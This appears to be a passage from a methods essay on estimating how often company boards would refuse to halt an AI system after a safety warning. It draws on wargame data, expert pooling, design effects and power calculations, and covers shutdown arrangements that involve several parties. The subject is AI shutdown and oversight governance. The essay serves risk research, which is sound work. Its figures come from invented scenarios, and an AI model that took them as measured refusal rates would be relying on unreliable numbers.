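### Why 48 players are not 48 observations

The pilot's 48 players voted privately after spending two hours persuading one another, so their votes are not independent. Entering them into the formula as 48 independent votes would give a far too confident estimate. If all 48 players voted for the halt, the estimate would fall to 1/50, or 2%, with an upper bound of 6%.

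Researchers in education have the same problem when they study whole classes. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, correct for it with the design effect,

DE = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

m is the size of each group, and ICC is the intracluster correlation, which measures how alike the members of a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than members of different groups, and 1 if they are identical. With groups of twelve and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5. The 48 votes therefore carry about as much information as 48 / 6.5, or about 7, independent votes. With seven votes, the estimate is 11% and the upper bound is 31%.

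The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and it is high by the standards of education research. Naqvi and colleagues give a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching delivered to whole clinical sites or programmes, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. At 0.05, the 48 votes would be equivalent to 31 independent votes. But students usually sit their exams alone, whereas board members hear the same arguments and must decide together, so a much higher value seems reasonable. We can't estimate the correlation from the pilot because everyone in it voted the same way.

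Making the groups larger adds little evidence. If votes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, four groups are worth at most eight independent votes, even with a hundred people in each. In any case, the sample size to enter is the number of boards, as with RAND's four groups.

### From the game to a real board

With all twenty games, the refusal rate is 20%. Turning this into an estimate for real boards requires two more numbers. One is the share of boards refusing in the game that would have ordered the halt in reality, perhaps because a player only wanted to see what the AI would do. The other is the share of boards halting in the game that would have refused with real shares and customers to lose. If these are 10% and 30%, the refusal probability for a real board is

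0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.18 + 0.24 = 42%.

The corrected refusal probability is more than twice the rate in the games, and over half of it comes from boards that ordered the halt when they played. Under these assumptions, the real refusal probability would be 30% even if every game ended in a halt.

More games would not fix this, just as more runs of a language model don't remove its bias. If the true value behind the 30% estimate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the refusal probability could be anywhere from 26% to 58%.

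Running many simulated games does not guarantee precise estimates. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), language models played 3,615 games about a dispute over Greenland, producing 108,450 recorded actions. The researchers still rely mainly on the direction of the effects and the ranking of the models, and they treat the effect sizes as a description of how much the models vary rather than as precise estimates.

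To learn the missing shares, the team would need people who have faced the same decision in a game and in reality. Boards will rarely provide such pairs, but an AI company could rehearse smaller decisions, such as whether to pause an evaluation after an alarm, and compare them with the same staff's decisions in real alarms. Suppose staff halted in ten rehearsals but refused in three of the matching real cases. With a uniform prior, the share who refuse after halting in rehearsal would lie between 11% and 61%, which puts the overall refusal probability between 27% and 67%. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but they provide evidence of how often people who halt in a rehearsal refuse in reality, which another thousand games would not.

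### When several parties can refuse

The board may not control every copy of the model. A cloud company might host the copies that customers use, and a foreign partner might run another under licence. If each party can switch off only its own copies, a single refusal prevents a complete shutdown. If each of the three has a 42% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%.

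But the decisions are connected, because all three parties receive the same warning. Say that half of all warnings are faint, and each party refuses 74% of the time after a faint warning and 10% of the time after a clear one. Each still refuses 42% of the time on average. The chance that at least one refuses is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.26³) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9³) = 63%.

It is lower than 80% because the refusals tend to happen together, after the same faint warnings.

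If any one party can stop every copy, a shared warning has the opposite effect and makes the system more likely to keep running. A government might want this arrangement as a safeguard, since the system keeps running only if every party refuses to shut it down. If the parties decided independently, they would all refuse 0.42³, or 7%, of the time. With the mixture of faint and clear warnings, they all refuse 20% of the time. Adding people who can shut the system down therefore helps less if they all rely on the same report.

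The parties may also react to one another. If they are rival companies that must each stop their own model, the first to halt gives the others a chance to take the lead. Suppose the first company halts 58% of the time, and each of the other two then refuses 60% of the time. All three halt only 0.58 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 9% of the time, so the chance of at least one refusal is about 91%. Multiplying separate estimates can therefore give a probability that is too high or too low, so forecasters should ask experts how each party would respond if another had already stopped or refused.

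### Three experts who disagree

The plain average of the experts' answers (2%, 20% and 60%) is 27%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so the three answers become 0.0204, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.00765, and its cube root is 0.197. Converting back to a probability gives 0.197 / 1.197, or 16%.

The two methods make different assumptions about why the experts disagree. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the plain average is right if one expert has a sound view, the others add nothing, and nobody knows which expert has the sound view. For example, one of the three might believe that directors nearly always obey a safety team, while another believes that they protect the company. If each view is equally likely to be correct, the probability of refusal is the average of the three experts'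 probabilities.

The geometric mean of the odds suits cases where the people who give more extreme answers know more. A commenter on the post describes a simulation in which experts watch the same evidence build up but stop at different times. Those who have seen the most tend to give the most extreme answers, and averaging the log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean, beat the plain average across a wide range of settings. The commenter says it also does consistently better on real yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Forecasters can check their answers to those questions against the outcomes, but nobody has yet been able to do this for refusals by AI boards.

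The geometric mean is very sensitive to answers near zero. If the lowest expert had said 0.2% instead of 2%, the plain average would still be about 27%, but the geometric mean would halve to 8%. An answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the others thought. The plain average is sensitive to unusually high answers instead. Another commenter imagines nine people who give a lottery ticket a one in 100 million chance of winning and one who gives it one in ten. The average of their answers is about 1%.

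The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose the possible outcomes are a full halt, a partial halt and a refusal, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the odds this way gives each outcome a probability of about 32.5%, for a total of 97%. Rescaling the figures fixes the total, but the probability of refusal then depends on how many other outcomes the team asked about.

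Before choosing a formula, the team should check that the expert who said 2% took the warning as given. Without that expert's answer, the plain average is 40% and the geometric mean is 38%, so most of the difference between the two methods comes from that answer. If all three experts understood the question, the plain average is probably the better choice, because they seem to disagree about how boards behave and nothing suggests that the expert with the most extreme answer has seen more evidence.

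### The case against giving a number

The same invented evidence has now produced estimates of 16%, 20%, 27% and 42%. A sceptic could reasonably say that the team should not publish any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make this case about forecasts of human extinction. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or relying on personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no close precedent and no theory comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

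A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because it is weak evidence of skill with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would get the better Brier score. They also suspect that estimates of the probability of extinction are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

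Their main objection is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number nobody can explain isn't one. They don't object to companies using such forecasts privately, or to forecasts of more ordinary matters such as AI's economic effects.

The objection about track records is much weaker for refusal, because the probability of refusal is likely to be in the tens of percent rather than one in a million. If boards refuse 40% of the time, a forecaster who says 40% has a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 20% after about 65 decisions. Real boards won't face 65 shutdown decisions soon, but players in wargames can. There are also past cases to learn from, although none is a close match.

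The objection about justification is harder to answer. The 20% comes from counting games, but the 30% used to raise it to 42% was a guess. A minister who quoted only the 42% would be presenting a figure that depends partly on a guess as if it were a measurement.

*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a Metaculus employee, defends numerical probabilities even for events without clear precedents. People will make claims about the future anyway, and words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Numbers also show how opinion changes as news arrives. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers and politicians were making vague and contradictory predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February. A change in the estimated probability of refusal after a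 new law or a rival's promise to stop could be more informative than the estimate itself.

A reader commenting on the original essay gave a stronger reply. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, so a good policy should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but it is hard to avoid assuming some probability. For example, a government that leaves shutdown decisions to company boards, with no backup, is acting as if the chance of refusal were low.

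An uncertain estimate can still settle some decisions. Suppose a rule making a halt the default would do 2 units of harm per warning and prevent half of all refusals, and each refusal causes 40 units of expected harm. The rule is worth having if 0.5 × 40 × r is greater than 2, where r is the refusal probability, so r must be above 10%. All four estimates are above 10%, so the team wouldn't have to choose between them. The evidence would be too weak to decide on a measure that is only worth having above 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise governments to prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

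### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two other quantities, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

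Lohn explains the difference with a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you assume the hidden sides resemble those you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

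For the board, each expert's view becomes three numbers that add up to 1: evidence for refusal (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Ideally, the team would ask experts for these numbers directly. If it has only probabilities, it can choose a reliability for each expert, multiply the expert's probabilities by it, and count the remainder as ignorance. Lohn uses 30% as an illustration. The expert who said 20% then contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for refusal, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 against it, and 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 of ignorance.

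| Expert's answer | For refusal (C) | Against refusal (N) | Ignorance (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.006 | 0.294 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The bottom row uses logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each column and rescales the results to add up to 1. Belief in a refusal is 4%, and its Plausibility is 1 − 0.22 = 78%. The probability, C / (C + N), is still 16%, which is also what the geometric mean of the odds gives. The experts have given little reason either to think that the board would refuse or to rule it out.

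An official who wants to know whether it is safe to rely on the board should use the 78%, and a journalist who wants to accuse the directors of planning to ignore warnings should use the 4%, but neither figure is the probability of a refusal.

Logarithmic pooling is meant for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. If each had studied separate evidence, Lohn would use another method, such as Dempster's rule, which multiplies the experts' numbers and redistributes the part on which they contradict each other. Here that gives a Belief of 14% and a Plausibility of 53%, because three independent sources leave less ignorance than one. The team would have to decide which case applies, but logarithmic pooling seems more appropriate because all three experts read the same scenario and probably know the same few precedents.

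The method can also show what experts disagree about. The experts who said 2% and 60% might both have a Belief of only 1%, with numbers such as [0.01, 0.49, 0.50] for the first and [0.01, 0.007, 0.983] for the second. They would agree about the evidence for refusal but disagree about whether there is any good evidence that boards obey warnings. The team could then look for that evidence instead of asking the experts to debate how selfish directors are.

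Lohn admits that these are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", that the rules for combining evidence can give strange results, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. The 30% reliability has no better basis than the guess used to correct the games. Doubling it to 60% would lower the Plausibility from 78% to 54% without any new evidence. The approach is most useful as a reason to also ask each expert how strong the evidence for a refusal is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is, and to publish the answers next to the probability.

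### Measuring the effect of a rival's lead

An experiment could remove some of this ignorance. To test whether a close rival makes refusal more likely, the team could tell half of its boards that the nearest competitor is two months behind and the other half that it is two years behind, and keep everything else the same.

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) sets out rules for this kind of game, based on the team's own online and board game about nuclear conflict. Researchers should assign players at random, change one thing at a time, make the game repeatable and, where they can, record what players do automatically. They should avoid hinting at the result they expect. For the shutdown board game, this means giving every group the same written options, including a full halt, a partial halt, a delay and carrying on. The facilitator should follow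 a script and not rule on whether the halt works.

The team also has to decide how many games to run. Let p₁ and p₂ be the refusal rates in the two conditions. Naqvi and colleagues give the number of games needed in each condition as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the rival makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For refusal rates of 20% and 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or 79 games in each condition. A slightly more cautious version of the test needs 82 in each, or 164 in total. Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% would take about 290 in each.

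With twelve players per board, 164 games would need 1,968 people. Smaller boards would require fewer people without losing much precision, because precision depends far more on the number of boards than on the number of players. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the International Crisis Wargame, which had only about five players per team. With five players per board, the shutdown study would need about 820 people.

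The university team could also study two factors at once, as Schneider and colleagues did. It would combine a close or distant rival with a faint or clear warning and use 41 boards for each of the four combinations. The team would still have 82 boards with a close rival and 82 with a distant one, and could also measure the average effect of the warning from the same 164 games.

Players would be hard to find even online. Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021) report in *Experiences with SIGNAL* that thousands of people played the nuclear game, but it was often hard to find even three online at the same time. Staff took turns on "play duty" to fill empty places, and most of the sessions recorded for research used paid participants. A board needs more than three people, so the team would probably have to schedule and pay for every session.

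A much smaller study would be a poor compromise. With 20 games in each condition, the team would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 20% and 40%. The observed difference would have to reach about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant, so any significant result in that direction would exaggerate the true 20-point difference.

When Lamparth and colleagues enlarged their game from 21 teams to 48, the apparent effect of the AI weapon's accuracy disappeared, though players did respond to whether China was trying to escalate the crisis. A null result also needs caution. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Washington think tank CSIS ran crisis games in 2023 that randomly varied what experienced players knew about a rival's AI, and it observed no effect on their strategy. This could mean that the rival's AI doesn't matter or that there were too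 few games to detect its effect. The university team should therefore publish a range for the difference as well as whether it was significant.

Even a study with 164 games would measure a rival's effect on players, not on real boards. If the earlier guesses about transfer error apply equally in both conditions, refusal rates of 20% and 40% in the game correspond to 42% and 54% for real boards. The effect on real boards would then be in the same direction as in the game, but 12 percentage points instead of 20.
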